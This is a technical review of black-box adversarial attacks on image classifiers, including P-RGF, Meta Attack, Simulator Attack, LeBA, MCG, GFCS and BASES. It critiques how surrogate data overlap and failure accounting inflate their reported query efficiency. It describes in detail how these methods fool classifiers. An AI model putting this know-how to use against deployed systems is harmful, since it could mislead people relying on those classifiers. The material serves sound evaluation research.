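| Reference models' training images | Maximum dropout | Queries per success | Failure rate | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bandits-TD) | – | 713 | 1.2% | 824 |
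| 2,000, none shared with the target | 0 | 519 | 9.6% | 1,429 |
| 2,000, none shared with the target | 50% | 392 | 0.3% | 421 |
| 10,000, none shared with the target | 0 | 239 | 3.2% | 551 |
| 10,000, none shared with the target | 50% | 212 | 0.3% | 241 |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 0 | 59 | 1.4% | 198 |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 50% | 111 | 0.2% | 131 |

Without dropout, the weakest reference models lower the average from 713 queries per success, the figure with no surrogate, to 519, but they also make the attack fail eight times as often. When failures are counted, the attacker would have done better without a surrogate. With dropout, the same models halve the average, and models trained on the target's own data reduce it by 84%. An experimenter who reports only that last case would be describing the same search method with an advantage most attackers would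 not have.

This experiment cannot fully separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of overlap with the target's training set. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 images adds none of the target's training images, yet with dropout it cuts the average from 421 to 241, so more data of the right kind evidently helps even when no image is shared. Yan and colleagues credit this gain to reference models that generalise better. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 images both increases the size fivefold and switches to the target's own training set. Training the reference models on 50,000 new images from the same source would have separated the two effects.

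The number of reference models mattered much less. With the 2,000-image set and dropout, the attack needed 400 queries per success with a single VGG-19 and 392 with all five models, perhaps because dropout already draws many different gradients from one model. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) tested a different way of using surrogates and found that combining them helped, especially in targeted attacks, but could hurt when some were much better than others.

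Later comparisons often favoured both attacks by using surrogates trained on the target's training set. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) did this in what it calls a closed-set scenario. On CIFAR-10, the Subspace Attack's median was 10 to 12 queries, close to the 12 to 14 that Yan and colleagues found with shared data and far below the 60 they found with 2,000 separate images and full dropout.

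Even with shared data, the two attacks did not always beat a surrogate-free one. In the same comparison, SignHunter, which uses only the target's scores, succeeded on every image against four ImageNet targets, averaging 219 to 316 queries. P-RGF averaged 336 to 528 queries and the Subspace Attack 533 to 632, and both failed on some images for every target. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, however, P-RGF needed fewer queries per success than SignHunter on all four targets and succeeded more often on two of them.

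### What a downloaded model contains

Papers can truthfully describe an attacker who downloads an ImageNet classifier as having no data, but the classifier's gradients still reflect which shapes, textures and backgrounds separate the classes in ImageNet. If the target was also trained on ImageNet, many of the same features will affect its predictions.

The download also includes the target's list of classes. To lower the target's confidence that a picture shows a koala, the attacker computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss for "koala", so the surrogate needs an output for koalas. If the target sorted animals into different categories, the attacker would first have to match the surrogate's outputs to the target's. Two standard ImageNet classifiers have the same thousand outputs, so no matching is needed. Usually they were also trained on exactly the same images, including any with wrong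 labels.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that two models that fit the same data well learn similar internal representations, even if their weights differ, and that this helps explain why attacks transfer between them. They call this a lemma but offer no proof, only intuition and maps of the image regions that models rely on.

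The survey by Suya and colleagues places both P-RGF and the Subspace Attack under complete overlap. The Subspace Attack's reference models were not trained on the target's training images, but the survey also counts fresh samples from the same source as complete overlap. It places all the attacks that combine full scores with pretrained surrogates in this category. Half of the 24 cells in the survey's grid contain none of the surveyed attacks.

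| Attacker's data at the start | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little to train on | Studied | Studied | Studied | Studied |
| No overlap, enough | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Partial overlap, too little | Studied | Empty | Empty | Studied |
| Partial overlap, enough | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Complete overlap, too little | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |
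| Complete overlap, enough | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |

The survey lists only one query attack with partial overlap, a version of Square Attack that learns in advance how to choose its random changes. Pretrained surrogates with partial or no overlap appear only in the survey's transfer attacks, and most of the evidence on what happens without shared data comes from those attacks.

### Experiments with less overlap

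A transfer attack depends entirely on its surrogate, so any weakness in the surrogate's data should be easy to see. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, separated the effect of overlap between the surrogate's and target's training data from the effect of training set size, which Yan and colleagues had not done. They trained each model on only half of a dataset, such as 30,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits. The surrogate and target could then share anything from none to all of their images while both training sets stayed the same size. They varied class overlap in the same way. On CIFAR-100, each model learned 50 of the 100 classes, and the two sets of classes overlapped to different degrees. The surrogate and target always had the same architecture.

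Removing shared data could reduce success considerably, but success did not rise steadily with the overlap in images or classes, and the pattern differed between datasets. Suya and colleagues cite this work as showing that less overlap can significantly undermine an attack. That is accurate but omits the irregularity, which matters to an attacker who has one attempt and must guess beforehand whether it will work.

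Richards and colleagues also proposed a method for attackers who don't know the target's classes. The attacker repeats the attack many times, each time hiding a random selection of the surrogate's class outputs, and averages the resulting changes to the image, so that the result depends less on any class the target may lack. They report that this method lets the attacker estimate a reliable lower bound on the success rate.

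Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, wanted to test the models of large technology companies through their public interfaces but did not know what data to train a surrogate on. So they built a controlled version of the problem with three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. For each task they collected 10,000 images through Bing and another 10,000 through Google, trained models on each set, and ran nearly 13,000 tests with 13 attacks. Attacks were less effective when attacker and target differed in the source of their images, in the balance between classes or in architecture, and a difference in architecture reduced effectiveness the most.

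Alecci and colleagues' models were not wholly independent even when the images came from different search engines. Each was a pretrained network fine-tuned for the new task, so a surrogate and a target with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights. This may partly explain why changing the search engine did less harm than changing the architecture. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) has since applied the same scheme to detectors of faked media, on the grounds that real attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution.

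Jalwana and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how much shared data and classes inflate transfer results. They list 18 earlier attack techniques and find that most were tested with surrogates and targets trained on overlapping data. For their own experiments, they downloaded about two million images from sources such as Flickr and Google by searching for ImageNet's class names. They chose 25 classes, removed irrelevant pictures by hand and trained surrogates on about 1,000 images per class. Some surrogates learned to distinguish a single class from everything else, and others learned 14 or 25 classes.

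They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into small image changes, to fool these surrogates on any image. They added its output to images shown to three target models, all public ImageNet classifiers, and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average. For comparison, they repeated the test with public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates.

| Surrogates | Downloaded images, 2 classes | Downloaded images, 14 classes | Downloaded images, 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
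|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Surrogates trained on the target's own data and classes did more damage than the 25-class surrogates in every row, by 4 to 14 points. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that such prior knowledge makes attacks look stronger than they are. The experiment convincingly shows the direction of the effect, but not how much of it comes from the data, because the source of the images, their number and the number of classes all change in the last column. In the first row, going from two classes to 25 with downloaded images added 20 points, five times as much as the final move to ImageNet. A surrogate trained on downloaded images of all 1,000 classes might close much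 of the gap.

The setting also gives the attacker more information than the title suggests. Searching by ImageNet's class names requires knowing roughly what the target recognises, although ten of the 25 labels were not among its classes. Jalwana and colleagues describe no check for overlap between the downloaded pictures and ImageNet. If many pictures were in both, the true inflation would be larger than the table indicates.

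When they reversed the roles and attacked their own models with ImageNet surrogates, the pattern was less regular. Averaged over all surrogates, accuracy fell by 31 points for two-class targets and by 50 for 25-class targets. But with the first set of surrogates in the table, it fell by 44 points for 14-class targets and by only 27 for 25-class targets.

An attacker who lacks the right training data can partly make up for it by querying the target. In a further test with two-class surrogates, Jalwana and colleagues changed an image step by step towards another class, querying the target for labels until they had two similar images that it labelled differently. Training the surrogates on 10,000 such images per class improved the attack by 5.1% over the version without queries. That is a small gain for tens of thousands of set-up queries, and an attacker with few images to attack is unlikely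 to save enough queries to make up for them.

Differences between the surrogate's and the target's training data should harm prior-guided attacks less than transfer attacks, because prior-guided attacks can test the surrogate's guidance before using it. *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) provides some support for this. In one of its tests, the surrogate was trained on CIFAR-10 and the target on CIFAR-100, with no classes in common. The method did worse than with shared training data, but in most cases it still reduced the number of queries that existing attacks needed.

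### When complete overlap is a reasonable assumption

One of two serious arguments for giving the attacker the target's data is that this assumption may often be true. Companies rarely train an image classifier from scratch when they can download a good one and fine-tune it, and an attacker can download the same one. Alecci and colleagues include the case where attacker and target both use the standard dataset and the best available architecture. Richards and colleagues call a shared architecture reasonable because so many systems reuse networks such as ResNet. Both groups argue from common practice, but neither counts how many deployed models were built from public ones.

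Fine-tuning also does not fully justify the usual experiment. A company that fine-tunes a public model keeps many of its learned features, but normally replaces the list of classes and adds its own images. A realistic experiment would attack the fine-tuned model using the original public model as the surrogate. Using one complete ImageNet classifier to attack another also gives the attacker the target's final classes and all of its training data.

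The other argument is that a security test should be cautious and assume a well-informed attacker, because training data can leak and a defender cannot know what an attacker has obtained. A model that withstands attacks under complete overlap would then be at least as safe against attackers with worse data. This holds only if better data reliably makes attacks stronger, and Richards and colleagues' irregular results show that it sometimes doesn't. A cautious tester should therefore try several degrees of overlap, and a tester who wants the true worst case should also give the attacker the target's weights.

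Experiments with complete overlap show how a model fares against an attacker who has its training data but not its weights. If every attack gets the same surrogates, the comparison also shows which method makes the best use of good ones. But these results don't justify predicting similar query counts for a private model trained on private data. Richards and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a classifier to judge patients' pain from their faces. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool the classifier, but could not query it beforehand and probably would not know its categories. We can't estimate that patient's chances from P-RGF's average of 265 queries on ResNet-50.

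## Meta-trained attacks: Meta Attack, Simulator Attack, LeBA and MCG

P-RGF and the Subspace Attack use surrogates that stay the same across images, while other attacks improve their guidance by learning. Meta Attack and Simulator Attack train on local classifiers before they query the target. LeBA learns from the target's outputs from one image to the next, and MCG does both. Local training uses no target queries, but the attacker needs suitable classifiers to train on. Learning across images means later images need fewer queries, so the average query count depends on how many images the experimenters attacked.

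### Practising on local classifiers

Meta-learning trains a network to adapt to a new task from a few examples. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, used it to predict gradients. Their Meta Attack trains a small network that receives an image and outputs a guess at the target's gradient. The attacker first runs the same images through several local classifiers and records each one's exact gradients. Fitting the gradients of one classifier counts as one task. In each round, the training algorithm copies the network's current weights θ and adjusts the copy to fit classifier i, which gives the weights θ_i. After doing this for all n classifiers, it updates the original:

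θ ← θ + η · (1/n) Σ (θ_i − θ),

where η is a step size. The weights settle at a point from which a few further adjustments suit any of the local classifiers and, the attacker hopes, an unfamiliar one as well.

For CIFAR-10, the target was a ResNet-18 and the three local classifiers were VGG-13, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, the targets were VGG-19 and ResNet-34 and the local classifiers were VGG-13, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, so each target shared an architecture family with at least one local classifier. The gradients came from 10,000 images in each dataset's training set.

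During the attack, Meta Attack must regularly correct its network by querying the target. On CIFAR-10, it selects the 500 image values where the last gradient was largest at every fifth step and measures the slope at each with two queries. It fine-tunes the network on these measurements and uses the network's predictions for the steps in between. Each correction takes 1,000 queries, so the reported average of 1,583 queries per image allows only one or two corrections.

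Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, trained a surrogate, the Simulator, to imitate a classifier's scores instead of its gradients. They ran the surrogate-free attack Bandits against 14 local networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 16 for Tiny ImageNet, and recorded each attack as 100 pairs of queries and their scores. During training, the Simulator adapts to the first 50 pairs of a recording, and the algorithm then updates the Simulator's starting weights to reduce its errors on the other 50. This took 72 hours on one GPU, not counting the time to train the local networks.

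The 30,000 recordings contain six million queries that local networks answered instead of the target. Both Simulator Attack and Meta Attack therefore start with no set-up queries to the target. If the target had answered those six million queries, the set-up would have taken about as many queries as data-free extraction.

Once trained, the Simulator replaces the target for most queries in a Bandits attack, which makes two queries per step. Simulator Attack sends the first ten pairs of queries to the target, and after that only every fifth pair. It sends the rest to the Simulator, which it refits during the attack to the target's ten latest pairs of outputs.

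Meta-training the Simulator assumes that the attacker has many classifiers for the target's task. Like the surrogate in P-RGF, the Simulator and its local networks need the target's list of classes. For a private service with its own categories, the attacker would have to collect labelled images and train a dozen networks. Ma and colleagues used target models with different architectures from the local networks, but they took their meta-training images from the standard training sets. They say, however, that any images from the internet would work.

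Meta Attack is less tied to one task because its network outputs only a gradient. Du and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and used it on Tiny ImageNet, and vice versa. In untargeted attacks, it needed 8% to 12% more queries than a version trained on the target dataset. An attacker with models for a roughly similar task might therefore do nearly as well.

### What the practice saved

Du and colleagues compared their trained network with one that started from random weights. Averaged over three datasets, training cut queries by 30% and raised the success rate by 7%. The exact saving is uncertain because their figures disagree. For untargeted attacks on MNIST, they list 749 queries per image for Meta Attack in the main results, but in the appendix they give the reported result as 1,103, compared with 1,721 for random weights.

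For Simulator Attack, a similar test suggests that the practice contributed little. Every version in the table fooled the target, a CIFAR-10 classifier called PyramidNet-272, on all images under an ℓ2 limit.

| Version | Average queries | Most queries on any image |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, with no Simulator | 151 | Not given |
| Simulator with random starting weights | 105 | 1,470 |
| Simulator with ordinary training | 102 | 1,374 |
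| Simulator with meta-training | 92 | 834 |

Of the 59 queries saved per image, 46 were saved without meta-training or local classifiers. A randomly initialised network can hardly learn to imitate a classifier from ten pairs of queries, so the saving may have another cause. After the opening phase, Simulator Attack updates the image five times for each pair of target queries, while Bandits updates it once. Bandits might save many of the same queries by repeating its current direction for five steps, but Ma and colleagues did not test this. Meta-training did cut the number of queries for the hardest image by more than 40%.

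The comparison with P-RGF was also uneven. P-RGF had one surrogate, a ResNet-110, while Simulator Attack had 14 local networks, yet P-RGF used fewer queries on the same target, averaging 64. On the other three CIFAR-10 targets, Simulator Attack used fewer queries, 34 to 51 compared with 40 to 76 for P-RGF.

Accounting for unequal failure rates reduces Simulator Attack's apparent query advantage under the ℓ∞ limit. On PyramidNet-272, Simulator Attack averaged 779 queries per success with a 96.5% success rate, while Bandits averaged 1,015 with a 99.6% success rate. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, Simulator Attack averages 1,102 and Bandits 1,051. Ma and colleagues claim a reduction of "several orders of magnitude" over the baseline in their abstract, but describe it as up to twofold in their results section.

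Ma and colleagues also retrained Meta Attack with their own local networks, so this comparison is unusually well matched. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit, Meta Attack averaged 1,611 to 2,359 queries and Bandits 66 to 151. Du and colleagues had found the opposite, with 1,583 for Meta Attack and 4,491 for Bandits. The perturbation limits probably explain much of the reversal. Du and colleagues' adversarial images differed from the originals by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.34, while Ma and colleagues allowed 4.6. Under the larger limit, Bandits typically finished in fewer queries than the roughly 250 that Meta Attack used for one correction.

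It is not entirely clear whether these averages describe independent attacks. Both published algorithms take the trained network as an input for each image, which suggests that the network returns to the same weights every time, but neither Du and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues state this. If the network kept its adjustments, attacks on later images would have benefited from queries made on earlier ones.

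### LeBA: a surrogate that keeps learning

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LeBA (Learnable Black-Box Attack), whose main idea is learning from the target. LeBA starts with a single ready-made surrogate, normally the ResNet-152 that P-RGF used. It alternates between a transfer attack on the surrogate and a series of small trials on the target. Each trial changes a blurred spot in the image, and LeBA is more likely to pick spots where the surrogate's gradient is large.

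Every trial also gives information about the target's gradient. Suppose a change Δ to the image moves the target's probability for the correct class from P to P′. If g is the gradient of the surrogate's log probability for that class, the surrogate predicts a change of g·Δ. After every 24 trials, LeBA adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the average of

(g·Δ − γ(log P′ − log P))²,

where γ corrects for a difference in scale between the two models. A second, lightly weighted term pulls the surrogate's probability towards the target's. The same attack with this learning switched off is SimBA++, which makes a convenient control.

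To test whether the learning carries over to new images, Yang and colleagues ran LeBA on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept the surrogate's final weights. They then froze the surrogate and attacked 1,000 other images, once with these weights and once with the original ones. The averages below count each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Target | Original surrogate | Surrogate after 1,000 images | Reduction |
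|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 212.5 | 171.0 | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | 110.4 | 97.2 | 12% |
| VGG-16 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 2% |
| Inception-v4 | 362.2 | 323.5 | 11% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 558.0 | 523.8 | 6% |

This is good evidence that later images take fewer queries to attack, since only the surrogate's weights differed. The VGG-16 result could easily be chance, because three repeated runs of LeBA on that target, on the first set of images, varied by about four queries.

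On the first 1,000 images, LeBA averaged 302 queries against Inception-v3 and SimBA++ averaged 373. LeBA's average includes early images, attacked with a nearly unchanged surrogate, and late images, attacked with a surrogate trained on many earlier ones. It also reflects any learning during the attack on each image. Yang and colleagues did not test a version that keeps this within-image learning but restores the original weights after each image, so an attacker with one image cannot tell whether to expect a query count closer to 302 or to 373.

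How much of LeBA's lead comes from learning depends on the attack it is compared with. On Inception-v3, with failures included, the coarse-grid version of P-RGF averaged 731 queries, and SimBA++, which does no learning, accounts for 83% of LeBA's lead over it. Square Attack averaged 410 queries, and learning within or between images accounts for about two thirds of LeBA's lead over it. On VGG-16, Square Attack needed fewer queries than LeBA (142 against 155), even though it had no surrogate.

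### CG-Attack and MCG: generators of perturbations

MCG, the "meta conditional generator" in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, extends the earlier CG-Attack. Both use a generator that turns a random vector into a change to a given image. CG-Attack trains its generator on successful attacks against a surrogate. During an attack, it keeps most of the generator fixed and uses the target's scores to adjust the distribution of the random vectors, so that more of the generated changes succeed.

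MCG trains its generator with the same kind of update as Meta Attack, but treats each image, rather than each classifier, as a task. The generator learns to attack images on one surrogate, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Training doesn't use the target, so there are again no set-up queries.

During the attack, MCG takes three steps for each image. It first fine-tunes the surrogate's last three layers to match the target's scores for earlier images, their adversarial versions and the new image. It then tunes the generator to attack the new image on the updated surrogate. Finally, it uses the generator's output as the starting point for another attack, such as Square Attack. It also stores the target's new outputs from this last step for later use.

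The published ablation separates most of these components. It used Square Attack to complete the attacks on two ImageNet targets and averaged its results over successful attacks.

| Starting point for Square Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own stripes | 72.8 | 82.6 |
| Generator without meta-training or tuning | 48.6 | 39.1 |
| MCG with a fixed surrogate | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| MCG with a surrogate updated from earlier images | 31.7 | 24.8 |

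Carrying over what it learned from earlier images saved MCG 3.6 queries per image on ResNet-18 and 5.2 on VGG-16, both about 9% of its total saving. The share of images that fooled the model at the first attempt rose from 57.9% to 60.1% on ResNet-18 and from 70.4% to 71.3% on VGG-16. MCG's results would therefore have been nearly as strong if it had restarted for every image.

The rest of its advantage comes from the generator's very favourable training data. The ImageNet test used photographs from only ten classes, and the generator was trained on the training photographs of those same classes. With a CIFAR-10 surrogate, MCG cut Square Attack's average by 82% to 83% on CIFAR-10 targets, but by only 38% to 57% on CIFAR-100 targets.

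MCG's lowest query counts also seem to omit a query. Its median was 1 on many targets, meaning the generator's first output usually succeeded. But tuning the surrogate to the new image requires the target's scores for the unaltered image, which takes another query, so the true median in those cases is probably 2.

CG-Attack performed worse than Square Attack in the same ImageNet tests. In untargeted attacks, it succeeded on 89.6% to 96.5% of images, using 178 to 323 queries on average, while Square Attack succeeded on at least 99.4%, using 73 to 211. MCG's generator raised CG-Attack's success rate on all four targets.

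### How the number and order of images change the average

The number of images in an evaluation can determine which attack appears more efficient. Suppose an attack needs 300 queries for its first image and one fewer for each image after that, until it reaches 200 and stays there. Its average is about 296 queries over ten images, 251 over a hundred and 205 over a thousand. A rival that starts afresh on each image and always needs 250 queries would have a lower average over ten images, roughly the same over a hundred and a higher one over a thousand.

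The order of the images can also matter. LeBA empties its store of trials at the start of each image, so it learns nothing from an image that takes fewer than 24 trials to attack successfully. Putting difficult images first gives the surrogate more to learn from early on, while putting them last lets the attacks that need the most queries use a better surrogate. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger without repeating the evaluation with the images shuffled. Having attacked similar images earlier probably helps too. MCG's ImageNet test had only ten classes, so the target had often already scored images from the same class.

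A baseline that restarts for every image is at a disadvantage against an attack that keeps updating its surrogate, even if both begin with the same one. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, P-RGF and LeBA both started with ResNet-152, but only LeBA's copy improved over the next 1,000 images. P-RGF could use an improved surrogate just as easily. A matched test would give P-RGF the weights LeBA had learned and compare the two attacks on new images.

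The table below lists what each attack needed. The query counts are averages over successful untargeted attacks. They cannot be used to rank the four attacks, because the targets and perturbation limits differ.

| Attack | Local models | Data for training the attacker | Target queries before the first image | Learning across images | Reported per-image queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | 3 | Gradients for 10,000 images from the dataset's training set | None | Not stated | 1,583 (CIFAR-10) |
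| Simulator Attack | 14 | 30,000 recorded attacks on training images | None | Not stated | 34–92 (CIFAR-10, ℓ2) |
| LeBA | 1 | None beyond the ready-made surrogate | None | Yes | 146–514 (ImageNet, ℓ2) |
| MCG with Square Attack | 1 | ImageNet training images from the ten tested classes | None | Yes | 25–124 (ImageNet, ℓ∞) |

### Attack-specific training in two papers of September 2026

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* proposes Adversarial Scenario Attack to avoid the dependence on surrogates and extra training that it criticises in other attacks. The method uses a language model to suggest plausible edits to a photograph, such as different weather, and an image editor to make them. The paper reports local computing time, which few others do.

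| Attack | Training before the first image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Attack | 4.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| MCG | 19.3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Adversarial Scenario Attack | None | 26 seconds |

MCG's training adds little to the total time when the attacker has many images. The attack takes 18 minutes per image, so after 66 images it has taken longer than the training. Over 1,000 images, the training adds only about 70 seconds to each.

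The zero for Adversarial Scenario Attack covers only attack-specific training. The method relies on FLUX.2, an image editor with nine billion parameters, and the language model Gemma 4, both of which took far more computation to train than MCG's generator. An attacker can download both models, so the zero reasonably measures the attacker's own work. By the same rule, P-RGF's downloaded ResNet-152 would also count as zero, though a comparison should still list the downloaded models for both methods.

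The same paper re-tested the older attacks with at most 100 queries per image. MCG fooled a ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images, but fooled Swin and DeiT, two transformer-based classifiers, on only 23.8% and 26.6%. MCG's original ImageNet surrogate was also a ResNet-50. If the re-test kept that surrogate, the 82.6% comes from attacking a model with the same architecture, and perhaps the same weights. Adversarial Scenario Attack fooled each of the eight targets on 77.9% to 97.7% of images, but it can repaint a whole background, while MCG must keep the change to every pixel within a limit.

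In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) object to earlier reinforcement-learning attacks that train an agent in a separate phase and then use it on many images. In their view, a black-box attack normally aims to produce perturbations "independent of each other" with as few queries as possible. Their attack, RIBA, trains an agent from scratch for each image and stops when the image fools the target. They compare it only with attacks that use neither surrogates nor prior training.

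This avoids carried-over learning, but RIBA's settings still reflect some knowledge of the target. Krone and colleagues tuned them on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which is also the CIFAR-10 target in their main comparison. The nine combinations in their published ablation alone took about a million queries to that model, and the per-image averages exclude these queries. On this target, RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack 147.

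On ImageNet, where Krone and colleagues reused almost all the same settings, RIBA averaged more queries than Square Attack, with 239 against 221 on Inception-v3 and 311 against 204 on ViT-B/16. RIBA had the lower median on ViT-B/16, at 79 against 102. These results are better evidence of how RIBA would perform against an unfamiliar model. The tuning on CIFAR-10 may not explain the whole difference, since ImageNet images are also much larger.

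### Reporting an attack that learns

A fair report on an attack that learns as it runs would first give results with the attack reset to its original weights before every image. These are the results to compare with Square Attack or P-RGF, and the ones that matter to an attacker with a single image. The report would then give the number of queries needed for a new image after the attack has been run on, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 others, averaged over several random orders. It would also give the total number of queries sent to the target, including any used for tuning.

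In Yang and colleagues' tests of LeBA on Inception-v3, attacks on new images took an average of 212.5 queries with the original surrogate and no learning, and 171.0 with the surrogate trained on 1,000 earlier images. The attacks on those earlier images took about 302,300 queries in total, counting each failure at the query cap. An attacker who wanted to alter the first 1,000 images anyway would get the better surrogate without extra queries. One who cared only about later images would save 41.5 queries on each, and would have to attack about 7,300 of them to make up for the 302,300.

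## GFCS and BASES: few queries and many surrogates

GFCS and BASES, two attacks published in 2022, start afresh on every image and need no prior training, so no earlier queries to the target are missing from their averages. Using one surrogate, GFCS fooled three ImageNet classifiers in a median of 4 to 18 queries. BASES averaged two or three queries in targeted attacks, which are much harder, but it used 20 surrogates and ran an optimization over all of them before each query.

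### How GFCS searches

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) argues that earlier attacks relied too little on surrogate gradients. GFCS, short for "gradient first, coimage second", picks a surrogate at random and computes the gradient of its loss at the current image. It moves the image a fixed distance along that gradient, pulls it back inside the norm limit if necessary, and queries the target. If the target's loss rises, GFCS keeps the change. Otherwise it tries the opposite direction, and then the next surrogate.

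GFCS uses its fallback only when every surrogate's gradient has failed in both directions. The fallback gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1 and follows the gradient of a surrogate's weighted class scores. These are the output-diversified directions from *Diversity can be Transferred*, and they lie in the surrogate's coimage, the set of input directions to which it responds at all. For an ImageNet classifier, the coimage has at most 1,000 dimensions, one per class, while an Inception-v3 input has 268,203. Once one of these directions raises the target's loss, GFCS returns to the plain gradients.

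Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 images per target under the ℓ2 limit that P-RGF had used, with a cap of 10,000 queries. Their surrogates were either ResNet-152 alone or a pool of VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2. They also ran a version without the fallback, which behaves the same as full GFCS until the surrogate gradients first fail. Its results therefore show how many images GFCS can attack successfully before it needs the fallback.

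| Target | Median queries, one surrogate | Success, one surrogate | Success without fallback, one surrogate | Success without fallback, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 6 | 99.90% | 58.55% | 98.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 99.85% | 75.90% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 18 | 98.60% | 38.25% | 80.20% |

Lord and colleagues write that the search seldom reaches the fallback, which is true of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with four surrogates. With ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, however, about 62% of the Inception-v3 images needed it. The fallback typically takes around ten times as many queries as the gradient steps. The median query counts for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 don't reflect these extra queries, because more than half the images never reach the fallback. In targeted attacks with four surrogates, most images needed the fallback.

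The pool of four includes close relatives of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which probably helped. But on Inception-v3, which has no relative in either pool, the success rate without the fallback also rose by 42 points, and the median for the full attack fell from 18 queries to 9. Extra surrogates can therefore help even when none closely resembles the target.

In the same experiments, the baselines' results depended heavily on their settings. SimBA-ODS, which uses only the random output directions, needed a median of 117 queries on VGG-16 with its published step length and 15 with a step ten times as long. P-RGF's median fell from 128 to 48 when it used a later attack's settings. GFCS needed a median of 6 queries on VGG-16, so its advantage over SimBA-ODS is much smaller when SimBA-ODS uses the longer step. LeBA came closer to GFCS, with a median of 8, but it first trained its surrogate on 1,000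 other images, and the median excludes the queries spent on those images.

### How BASES searches

GFCS consults one surrogate at a time. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, combine all of theirs before each query. For a targeted attack, their method BASES looks for an image within the norm limit that minimizes

Σ w_i L_i(x),

where L_i(x) is the highest score that surrogate i gives to any other class, minus its score for the class the attacker wants. The weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1. BASES takes ten gradient steps on this weighted loss and sends the result to the target.

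BASES weights all surrogates equally for the first query. If that query fails, BASES picks one surrogate and makes two images, one with that surrogate's weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower. It queries the target with both, keeps the weights that gave the lower target loss, and moves on to another surrogate. With 20 surrogates, the search adjusts only 20 weights. Each round appears to continue from the last image BASES kept, so part of the improvement may come from the extra optimization steps rather than the new weights.

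Cai and colleagues took their surrogates and targets from Torchvision, a public library that then had 56 ImageNet classifiers. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images under an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The table gives the average number of queries, with success rates in brackets. TREMBA, an earlier attack, trains a generator on surrogates and then searches among its outputs.

| Target | BASES | GFCS | TREMBA |
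|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 3.0 (95.9%) | 101 (89.1%) | 92 (89.2%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.8 (99.4%) | 76 (95.2%) | 70 (90.5%) |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.8 (99.7%) | 86 (92.9%) | 100 (85.1%) |

These averages appear to cover only successful attacks, and BASES stopped after 50 queries while the other attacks were allowed 500. Counting every failure as 500 queries reduces BASES's advantage over GFCS on VGG-19 from 34-fold to sixfold. This count puts BASES at a disadvantage, because it might have succeeded on more images with a higher cap. On the other two targets, BASES failed so rarely that its advantage remains at least 20-fold.

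Cai and colleagues matched some of the assumptions by giving GFCS the same 20 surrogates as BASES, adapting it to the ℓ∞ limit and tuning its step length. TREMBA had only four surrogates, because it needs a separate generator for each target class and training more would have taken a lot of computation. When they also limited BASES to four, it still did better than TREMBA at low query counts, but TREMBA could reach a higher success rate with more queries.

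The first BASES query uses no feedback, so it is a transfer attack from the whole surrogate pool. It fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.5% of images, which is about three quarters of BASES's successes on that target. In a smaller test on VGG-19, the first query succeeded on 54% of images, and later queries raised the rate to 96%.

To test whether the weight search helps, Cai and colleagues started Square Attack from the same first image and let it run for up to 500 queries. On DenseNet-121, Square Attack succeeded on only about a third of the images on which the first query had failed, while BASES succeeded on nearly all of them. The weight search therefore helps, at least compared with a method that stops using surrogates after the first image.

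GFCS did not get that first image. If it had, and had then needed its usual 76 queries for each remaining image, its average on DenseNet-121 would have been about 20 queries. This would have reduced BASES's advantage from 42-fold to 11-fold. This is only a rough estimate, because the remaining images may be harder than average.

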